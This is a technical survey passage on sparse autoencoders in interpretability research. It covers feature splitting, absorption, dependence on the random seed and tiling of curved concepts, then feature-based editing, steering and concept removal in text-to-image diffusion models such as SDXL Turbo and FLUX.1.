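A single mathematics feature in a small dictionary may be replaced in a larger one by separate features for algebra and geometry, with none that responds to mathematics in general. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described this in 2023 and called it feature splitting. A direction fitted to algebra texts reconstructs the model's activations on those texts more accurately than a general mathematics direction does, and it needs fewer active features than the general direction plus a correction, but a small dictionary has too few features to include such specialised directions.

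In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma Scope that responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another that responded to tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained classifiers to identify a token's first letter from one feature, then two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 1.) By this test, sparser dictionaries split letters more often.

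This kind of split does little harm once noticed, because one can read and steer the features together. But finding every feature involved requires labelled examples of the concept, and much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they need no labels.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also described feature absorption, a fault that is harder to notice. A feature that appears to represent a general concept fails to activate on some examples, and a more specific feature activates instead. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a feature detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned as the first feature's with the "starts with S" direction found with a linear probe. But its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount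 of the S direction to the activation.

Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the feature for the word.

The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The token "sand" gives the activation $f_1$, and "short" gives $f_1+f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of autoencoders with a setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

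$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot h\big),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2\cdot h),\quad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1 .$$

On "sand" the feature values are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short" they are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The values on "short" add up to $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the S feature is silent on "short". The direction $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows, which the usual rule of fixed-length columns forbids. But if we rescale it to length 1, the sum becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 to 1.41. The number of active features also falls, from two to one, once absorption is complete.

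Training produced the same result on synthetic data with four perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept could occur only with another, more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general concept into the specific one and left the other two intact. The effect does not require a strict hierarchy. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature had a value of 1.00 when the general concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both were present.

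To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that a linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main letter features. They counted a token as a case of absorption if ablation showed that one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the spelling answer. Every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption, and wider and sparser dictionaries showed more. The true rates are probably higher, since the test misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) often found less absorption in dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens than in ones trained on 500 million.

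One remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and others proposed in 2025. A small set of its features must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes the small one, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the small set and "short" is not, silencing the S feature on "short" makes the small set's reconstruction worse. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The design does not discourage absorption when both features first appear in the same set. A later section covers dictionaries with an explicit hierarchy or graph.

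### Dependence on the random seed

If the data determined the features uniquely, and training found the optimum, two training runs would produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the language model Pythia 160M. Their two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for the initial weights. They paired features one to one across the two runs to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

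Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Features that recurred were easier to interpret on average, but some unmatched ones also had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it responded to fragments of words.

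Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the training loss, which has many local minima. Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. TopK dictionaries overlapped less than those trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. This may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 dictionaries, found that over 90% of features recurred.

Dictionaries with low overlap may still hold the same information. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, which found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two runs may therefore learn the same plane but different axes within it, much as in the rotation example with two Gaussian factors. The stability of the plane does not help with steering, which requires the right axis.

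Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens made reconstruction only modestly worse, but 2% of the features closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders for vision models, which require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries much more stable, and that a relaxed version allowing small departures from the averages reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders. But the restriction can make every run settle on the same mixture of concepts. If activations are sums of concept directions and "poodle" always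 comes with "dog", every average of activations that contains some "poodle" contains at least as much "dog".

### What each encoder can isolate

Sparse autoencoders may be unable to isolate some concepts, however well they are trained. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region of activation space in which a feature can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts produce activations at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A feature can isolate the concept at 1 or the one at 3, but any feature active at 2 will also be active at 1 or 3.

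In a TopK autoencoder, whether a feature is active depends on how its score compares with those of other features. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region where a feature is active as a wedge that spreads out from the origin. Wedges can separate concepts that point in different directions, but not concepts at different distances in the same direction. TopK also activates the same number of features for every input, which is a limitation because some concepts need more dimensions than others.

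They tested this on synthetic clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, and at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. In another test, on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. In their essay *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they write that a feature "will never activate" for a concept of the wrong shape. Their experiments support the weaker claim that features respond to such a concept but also to others.

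Their own design, SpaDE, compares the activation with a learned prototype $w_i$ for each feature:

$$z=\mathrm{sparsemax}(-\lambda\,s),\qquad s_i=\|h-w_i\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale factor, and sparsemax turns a list of scores into non-negative values that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. A feature can respond only near its prototype, which isolates the middle concept on the line, and the number of active features can vary. SpaDE had a perfect F1 score on both two-dimensional clusters. On the image-recognition network DINOv2, some of its features matched a few of ten photo classes perfectly, including gas pumps and English springers. But Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas superposition concerns activations that contain several concepts at once. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and its features can become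 too specialised.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts, such as temperature, have a continuous range of values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents several of them. In one middle layer, the days of the week lay on a loop, and temperatures, ages and colours also lay on smooth curves or surfaces. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They call such a curve or surface a manifold, but note that it may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

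An autoencoder can represent a loop in more than one way. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle. Two features can give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of every day, if a constant offset keeps their values positive. Alternatively, the dictionary can have one feature for each day. Representing a day generally takes two active features with the first method and only one with the second, so the sparsity penalty favours the second if the dictionary is large enough. Bhalla and colleagues call the second method tiling, because each feature covers one patch of the manifold.

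Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama's activations, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, needed on average far more features to reconstruct a manifold than the number of dimensions it occupied. The features covered overlapping patches of the manifold, and many were partly redundant. No single feature encoded the calendar year. Most autoencoders had some features that followed its last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

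Tiling also makes steering unreliable. If Wednesday is at $(1,0)$ on the circle, Thursday is at about $(0.62,0.78)$. Adding Thursday's direction to a Wednesday activation gives $(1.62,0.78)$. This is midway between the two days in angle but 80% further from the centre than either, so later layers receive an activation that no weekday normally produces. A loop can also be cut into patches in many equally good ways, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as one reason dictionaries vary between runs.

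Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features by fitting an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to data on which features are active on each input. The fitted model gives each pair of features a number for how strongly they tend to be active together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Features that tile a manifold tend to exclude each other, while features that span it together tend to be active together, so a strong positive or negative value can reveal a group. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Similarity between feature directions was a poor guide to the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

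### The theory of atomic features

Most of these results suggest that larger dictionaries are more fragmented and less reproducible, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that sufficiently large dictionaries recover stable features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed "atomic" features. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other suitable dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ active features. The uniqueness theorem in the previous section compared only dictionaries of the same size.

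A real dictionary probably has room for only $m$ features, with $m$ smaller than $M$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Peng and colleagues prove that a near-optimal dictionary approximately recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. A further theorem extends the result to simple hierarchies, in which a large enough dictionary should have features for both the general and the specific concepts.

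They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, a standard non-sparse alternative, shared at most 15%. They also found cases where splitting reversed. For each prefix, the table gives the share of inputs with that prefix that activated the best general feature for "starts with a".

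| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms. With room for one feature, a dictionary might learn a general "pet" direction. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

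This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider dictionaries and could not remove it by changing the width or sparsity. The number of active features may account for part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in their larger dictionaries, and when they allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the dip in the table disappeared. Their theory also assumes that a specific concept can be stronger than the general one. In the "short" example both strengths were 1. If the strength of $f_2$ were 3, the S feature's score would be $1-3\delta$, which is negative once $\delta$ exceeds a third. ReLU would then set it to zero, and the reconstruction would contain too much of $f_1$, so strong absorption would increase the reconstruction error. Absorption could still lower the overall training loss, though. When Chanin and colleagues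 varied the general concept's strength slightly in their synthetic data, training still produced partial absorption.

The evidence for atoms is limited. The features matched across dictionaries might be stable mixtures, and the proof's guarantee covers a smaller fraction of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. The proof also assumes that the permitted number of active features equals the unknown $K$. Nobody has shown that these predictions hold inside a text or image generator. The theory is consistent with the low overlap Paulo and Belrose found if common features recur across runs and rare ones vary, but their data only partly support this. The most frequently active features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but many unmatched features were active more often than the average shared feature.

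### Causal arrows between imperfect features

These faults matter when someone reads an arrow to or from a feature as a claim about a concept. For example, an arrow from the lower-case "l" feature to the model's spelling answer describes only part of the effect of "starts with L". Ablating that feature does not affect words with a capital L, so the experiment understates the concept's effect.

Absorption can reverse the sign of a relation. In the synthetic data of Chanin and colleagues, the general concept was present in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one, so the correlation between the two concepts is about +0.40. After complete absorption, the general feature is active in 20% of activations and the specific feature in a different 5%, which gives a correlation of about −0.11. Causal discovery from the feature values alone would show that the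 two tend to exclude each other. Ablation can also mislead. Ablating the S feature on "short" does nothing because the feature is already inactive, while ablating the "short" feature changes the spelling answer, which looks like an effect of the word's meaning on its first letter.

In a causal graph, a feature that responds to two concepts because its encoder cannot separate them combines the causes and effects of both. When several features tile one concept, such as the day of the week, the features for Wednesday and Thursday may have a strong negative association simply because a date falls on only one day, so an arrow from one to the other would be a mistake. The natural variable for the graph is the position in the weekly cycle, which has to be read from the whole group of features.

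If features appear in only one training run, researchers cannot check a causal arrow between them in another. Matches between features in different layers can also be misleading. The developers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that all its dictionaries started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers, so such matches are weak evidence that a concept persists from one layer to the next.

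## Finding, editing and removing concepts in image generators

A feature that matches its concept only roughly may still give useful control over a generated image, and anyone can see what changing it does. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) describe *One-Step is Enough* as the first study of sparse autoencoders inside a modern text-to-image diffusion model. They chose SDXL Turbo, a version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that can make an image in one to four denoising steps instead of dozens. Starting with a single step let them initially ignore how activations change during denoising.

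### Features in four blocks of SDXL Turbo

The denoising network of SDXL Turbo is a U-net. Its first half shrinks the grid of image positions in stages, its second half enlarges it, and skip connections carry activations directly from the first half to the second. The network has eleven transformer blocks. Each block updates the vector at every position using the vectors at the other positions and, through cross-attention, the words of the prompt.

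Surkov and colleagues trained one TopK autoencoder for each of the four blocks that affected the picture most. The autoencoder rewrites the block's *update*, which is the difference between its output and its input at grid position $(i,j)$:

$$\Delta_{ij}=D^{\text{out}}_{ij}-D^{\text{in}}_{ij}.$$

The update separates what a block contributes from what earlier blocks passed on. Captions for 1.5 million images yielded 384 million update vectors per block. The dictionaries used for editing each had 5,120 features, with at most 160 active at any position.

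Because every position has its own feature values, each feature has a map showing where in the picture it is active. Steering can likewise give the feature's direction $f$ a different weight at each position:

$$\Delta'_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}+A_{ij}f .$$

Setting $A_{ij}$ to zero outside a region confines the direct change to that region, although later layers can spread its effects.

Many other diffusion models, including SDXL itself, need a further adjustment because they use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampling program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

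$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Suppose $w$ is 7.5 and an edit shifts the estimate from either pass by $\delta$. Editing only the pass with the prompt shifts the result by $7.5\,\delta$, while editing both passes shifts it by only $\delta$ because the change cancels in the difference. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtract it in the other, which shifts the result by $14\,\delta$ in this simple model.

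The researchers changed features, looked at the results, and concluded that the blocks specialise. One block near the end of the shrinking half affects composition. In the enlarging half, one block adds details and the next sets colour, texture and style. The middle block was harder to interpret, and changing its features had less effect.

### The RIEBench editing test

To measure these effects, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a set of paired prompts that differ in one visual respect. For example, one prompt asks for a cute little pig with big eyes and the other for a bunny with the same description. SDXL Turbo draws both from the same starting noise, and a segmentation program outlines the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other. Let $s_i^{\text{pig}}$ be the average value of feature $i$ inside the pig's outline and $s_i^{\text{bunny}}$ its average inside the bunny's. The features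 are then ranked by the score

$$\gamma_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_k s_k^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_k s_k^{\text{bunny}}}.$$

A feature that accounts for 10% of the total in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.09. If a feature for big eyes has the same share in both, it scores zero. The program then redraws the bunny, adding some of the pig's features and subtracting some of the bunny's.

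A good edit makes the picture fit the target prompt better without changing much else. Surkov and colleagues measured fit with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and change with LPIPS, a distance between pictures that roughly follows human judgements of similarity. They took prompts for nine kinds of edit from an existing benchmark, inspected the first 50 examples of each, and kept those in which SDXL Turbo had drawn all the relevant properties and the outlines fitted. This left 296 pairs. The results therefore apply to properties that the model can already draw when prompted.

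For eight of the nine kinds of edit, the features achieved a better CLIP score for a given amount of change than either transferring individual neurons or transferring the whole update from one outlined region to the other (activation steering). The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture.

Activation steering, which uses no dictionary, was also highly effective. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more features, their results approached those of activation steering, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This is expected because all the features sum to nearly the whole update. The advantage of the dictionary is that one can transfer only part of the difference.

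They also counted how often the score selected features from each block. It mostly selected features from the style block for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from the detail block for other changes. It rarely selected features from the composition block, which surprised them because those features had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. One likely reason is that the paired pictures share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so they usually have the same layout. The score also ranks features by how their values differ between two pictures, not by the effect of changing them, so the counts are associations and weaker evidence of a block's causal role than the edits.

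### Separate dictionaries for different denoising steps

Most diffusion models take dozens of denoising steps, and a dictionary trained at one step may poorly describe the activations at another. Surkov and colleagues found that their one-step dictionaries still explained much of the variance over four steps of SDXL Turbo and 20 steps of SDXL. The active features also settled quickly, changing little from one step to the next. But a feature that stays active throughout can still have a different effect at each step.

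In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated 40,000 pictures and used other vision models to find and outline the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the overlap between the region where the feature was active and the outlined object was above 0.5, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

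They used these labels to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. For each position, they compared the labels of the active features with the object's name, using word vectors that place related words close together. At the first step, when the network's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, the overlap between the predicted and final regions was already about 0.26 in the middle block. Accuracy rose until the halfway point and then levelled off.

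An overlap of 0.26 is modest, and a rule that put every object in the centre of the picture would also score above zero. If the sampling program adds no fresh noise, the prompt and starting noise determine the picture, so its layout is in principle recoverable from the start. It is surprising that such a simple reading of the features recovers some of the layout.

Tinaz and colleagues then changed the features at different stages. To control layout, they tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position.

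| Stage of denoising | Layout edit | Style edit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Moved the object to the chosen quarter | Changed the composition without adding the style |
| Middle | Left the layout in place but distorted the picture | Added the style and kept the layout |
| Final | Changed only small details | Changed only fine texture |

In one case, a layout edit in the middle stage should have moved a large book to a corner, but instead it turned the teacup there into a book. The same type of edit can thus move an object at one stage and replace another object at a later stage.

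The layout results are convincing because the same objects moved when edited early and stayed in place when edited late. The failure to set a style early is harder to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features from the middle-stage dictionary, then picked the early features whose labels were closest in meaning to theirs. Those labels are lists of objects, which describe a cartoon look poorly, so the early edits may have used the wrong features. The early dictionary may also have had no feature for the style.

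Early layout edits also had to be very strong. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypassed the edits through the skip connections and the pass without the prompt. A very strong edit can overcome such leakage, but it also moves the activation further from those the network normally produces.

### One dictionary for the whole run

Separate dictionaries do not show which feature at one step corresponds to which at another. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead trained one autoencoder per layer for all steps and gave it the step number. Before encoding an activation $h$ from step $t$, they rescale and shift each of its coordinates by amounts that depend on the step:

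$$h_{\text{mod}}=h\,(1+\text{scale}_t)+\text{shift}_t .$$

This lets the encoder adjust for typical differences between noisy and clean inputs while each feature keeps the same identity throughout. Huang and colleagues applied it to PixArt, a diffusion transformer, which uses a uniform stack of transformer layers instead of a U-net.

The improvement over an ordinary autoencoder was small. On new data, the average squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.962 to 0.964. The dictionaries were also not very sparse. At the stated sparsity of 5%, about 3,700 of 73,728 features would be active at once. This is more than half of the 4,608 dimensions that Huang and colleagues give for an activation, so the uniqueness theorem for dictionary learning could not apply.

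Huang and colleagues found features for properties such as "near", "far" and "shadow", and showed edits that removed rococo ornament from a building and made a boy look older. To age the boy, they scaled the features that were most active for the intended result. Because the edits changed groups of features, they do not test a single "age" feature. Huang and colleagues presented the edits as examples and acknowledged that specialised editing methods still produce better pictures.

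Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a dictionary on the whole sequence of activations at one position. They took six evenly spaced steps from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Successive activations are so similar that a dictionary trained directly on the sequence would spend many features on material merely carried forward. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one and kept only the part that the prediction missed:

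$$r_i=h_i-(W_i h_{i-1}+b_i).$$

The autoencoder encodes the first activation and the five residuals $r_1,\dots,r_5$. Suppose a property appears at the second of four steps and then halves at each step, so its strength is 0, 8, 4 and 2. If the linear prediction for each step is half the previous value, the residuals after the first step are 8, 0 and 0. One feature can then represent the property's appearance at the second step, and the fitted predictions give its later values.

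The features became more specific in time, as intended. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the unpredicted change fell between two neighbouring sampled steps, compared with 4% of the features in a dictionary trained on the raw sequences. However, the reconstruction of the activations themselves was worse, with 47% of the variance explained instead of 58%.

To test whether the features could show when a change happened, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four known points during generation, then tried to identify that point from the five features whose values changed most. They were right in 60% of cases, while the dictionary trained on raw sequences did no better than chance (25%). In a related test, a classifier given all the features identified the right point in 45% of cases with the new method and 63% with a separate dictionary for each step. With separate dictionaries,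 each feature exists at only one step, so an active feature identifies the step but cannot be followed to the next one.

### Steering with equal distortion

None of this makes a dictionary better for editing. Yeung and colleagues compared the designs on the 296 RIEBench pairs, adjusting the strength of each edit so that every method changed the pictures by the same average LPIPS distance. They then used CLIP to measure how much closer the pictures came to the new prompt. The table shows these gains for some of the designs.

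| Design | Gain at distance 0.15 | Gain at distance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for residual sequences | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| One dictionary for raw sequences | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| Separate dictionaries for each step, residuals | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Separate dictionaries for each step, raw activations | 0.190 | 0.387 |
| First-step dictionary reused at every step | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | 0.106 | 0.204 |
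| No dictionary | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The differences between the designs are mostly smaller than the uncertainty. At a distance of 0.25, for example, the 95% interval for the residual method runs from 0.195 to 0.489. Its gain was clearly greater than that of only one other design, the shared dictionary, and only at the larger distance. Yeung and colleagues conclude that this test does not distinguish between the designs.

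The last row of the table matters most for judging sparse autoencoders as editing tools. That method simply adds the difference between the average activations of the two outlined regions, and its gains are in the same range as those of the other methods. However, the test does not favour dictionaries, because each one had to reproduce the full difference between two pictures, so the test could not show the benefit of choosing one or two features from that difference.

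### Dictionaries with few working features

Training an autoencoder that is useful for editing can be difficult on larger models. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. With standard training, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The autoencoders still explained over 60% of the variance in FLUX.1's activations, because most of that variance lies in a few dozen directions. Rescaling the activations before training, so that they had equal variance in every direction, reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

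Steering with the surviving features worked mainly when the prompt already suggested something related. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for prompts like "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a later layer can adjust only the kind of picture earlier layers have begun. Subtracting features was harder than adding them, because it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts.

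They also tried a second method, which needs less computation and uses actual activations from the training data as its dictionary. Its features and the autoencoder's scored about equally on interpretability when an AI model wrote and tested descriptions of them. But on inspection, the second method's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's represented objects such as hats and faces. So a feature can be easy to describe but not be the one needed for an edit.

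### Retrieving a feature by text

The editing tests above find features using information that a user may not have. RIEBench uses a second picture that already shows the wanted property, and Tinaz and colleagues needed a label for each feature. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a feature with a text query such as "red dress".

They first collect examples of what activates each feature. A diffusion transformer generates a fixed set of pictures. In each picture, they find where the feature has its largest value and cut out the surrounding patch. The search index includes only features that are active in at least 64 different pictures, and it keeps the 64 most strongly activating patches for each feature.

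SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared vector space, then turns each patch $P_{ij}$ into a vector $E(P_{ij})$. A weighted average of the patches summarises feature $i$:

$$v_i=\nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E(P_{ij})\big)\Big).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the feature's value at the patch, and $\nu$ rescales a vector to length 1. Xu and colleagues call $v_i$ the feature's visual centroid. They use the centroid only for searching and make the edit with the feature's direction in the dictionary.

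The simplest search picks the feature whose centroid is most similar to the vector for "red dress". But the best match might be a feature for dresses of any colour. The *contrastive* search therefore subtracts the vector for a reference text:

$$r=\nu\big(t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\big).$$

The result emphasises the colour, which is what the user wants to change.

A segmentation program then outlines the dress in the original picture. The model draws the picture again from the same prompt and noise, but at every denoising step the method changes the activations inside the outline:

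$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u .$$

The mask $M_p$ is 1 for positions inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat u$ is the feature's direction, adjusted for any preprocessing and scaled to length 1. $R(t)$ is the typical size of an activation at step $t$, so a given strength $\rho$ produces the same relative change at every step.

### Good reconstruction with an unused dictionary

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders, one for each combination of two one-step generators, five layers, three types of autoencoder and five kinds of preprocessing or initialisation. One TopK autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer while using only 1.5% of its features, but only 0.5% of the features they sampled from it were active in enough pictures to enter the index. Choosing by reconstruction alone would therefore favour an autoencoder with almost no searchable features.

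Centring the data, which means subtracting an average activation before training, usually increased the share of features in use. For L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, it made the index 1.8 to 4.4 times as large and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. The TopK autoencoders used for steering already had more than 12,000 indexed features without centring, and adding more did not reliably help.

### How far one feature can steer

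The steering test paired each of 100 target concepts with ten contexts, giving 1,000 cases. The targets included colours, materials, patterns and changes of shape. The original prompt left the property open in some cases and asked for a competing one in others. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to measure how much better the outlined region matched the target text, and LPIPS to measure how much the rest of the picture changed.

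They compared the single feature with two references. One, called Oracle Dense, used the full difference between the activations for the original picture and those for a picture made from the target prompt. The other generated a picture from the target prompt. For the single feature, the table gives results from the dictionary with the largest gain on each generator, with contrastive search. Gains are in thousandths, and the LPIPS change outside the outline is in brackets.

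| Generator | One feature | Oracle Dense | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 (0.17) | 38.8 (0.15) | 37.9 (0.39) |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 (0.05) | 29.0 (0.06) | 36.4 (0.29) |
| SANA | 30.0 (0.24) | 34.8 (0.22) | 39.3 (0.42) |

With the best dictionaries, a single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from Oracle Dense on the three generators. The averages over all 15 dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%. A single feature usually achieved less of the requested change than a new prompt did, but disturbed the rest of the picture much less. Contrastive search gave a larger average gain than direct search with every dictionary, but it did not consistently protect the rest of the picture.

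These percentages are optimistic. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the largest gain, which a user could not know in advance. The choice matters because, for one feature in their examples, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the outline without increasing the gain. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, so its errors could give an edit a higher score than a person would. The evidence is stronger for the comparison between the two kinds of search, since both had the same choice of strengths and the same scoring.

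### Removing a concept

A developer may want a generator to stop producing a concept, such as sexual images or a particular artist's style. Retraining can remove a concept by changing the model's weights. *SAeUron* (2025), by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja, instead suppresses features during generation, without changing the weights.

Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder on activations from all denoising steps. Their method ranks a feature highly if it accounts for a larger share of the activity when the unwanted concept is present than when the concept is absent. It then suppresses the chosen features whenever the model generates a picture. Surkov and colleagues say they modelled their RIEBench score on this way of choosing features.

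Removing a concept by suppressing its features can fail in two ways. If too few features are suppressed, the model may still generate the concept. For example, a "poodle" feature that has absorbed the general concept "dog" can still produce dogs after the "dog" feature is suppressed. Suppressing a feature that several concepts share, such as one for fur, may also damage images of cats and bears. A useful test must therefore check that the model no longer generates the removed concept and can still generate others.

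The UnlearnCanvas benchmark tests whether a model has stopped generating a chosen style or object but still generates the others. *SAeUron* reports that its method scored best among those compared and preserved the model's overall performance. It also reports removing several concepts one after another. The method depends heavily on the quality of the autoencoder, was less accurate for concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, and makes generation about 10% slower.

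Later work has tried to reduce the overlap between concepts by training the autoencoder with concept labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) says concepts are hard to remove because large diffusion models spread each one over many entangled activations, and it uses labels to tie concepts to features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets each concept use many features but trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of activity. Labels make the labelled concepts easier to target, but these methods no longer discover concepts by themselves.

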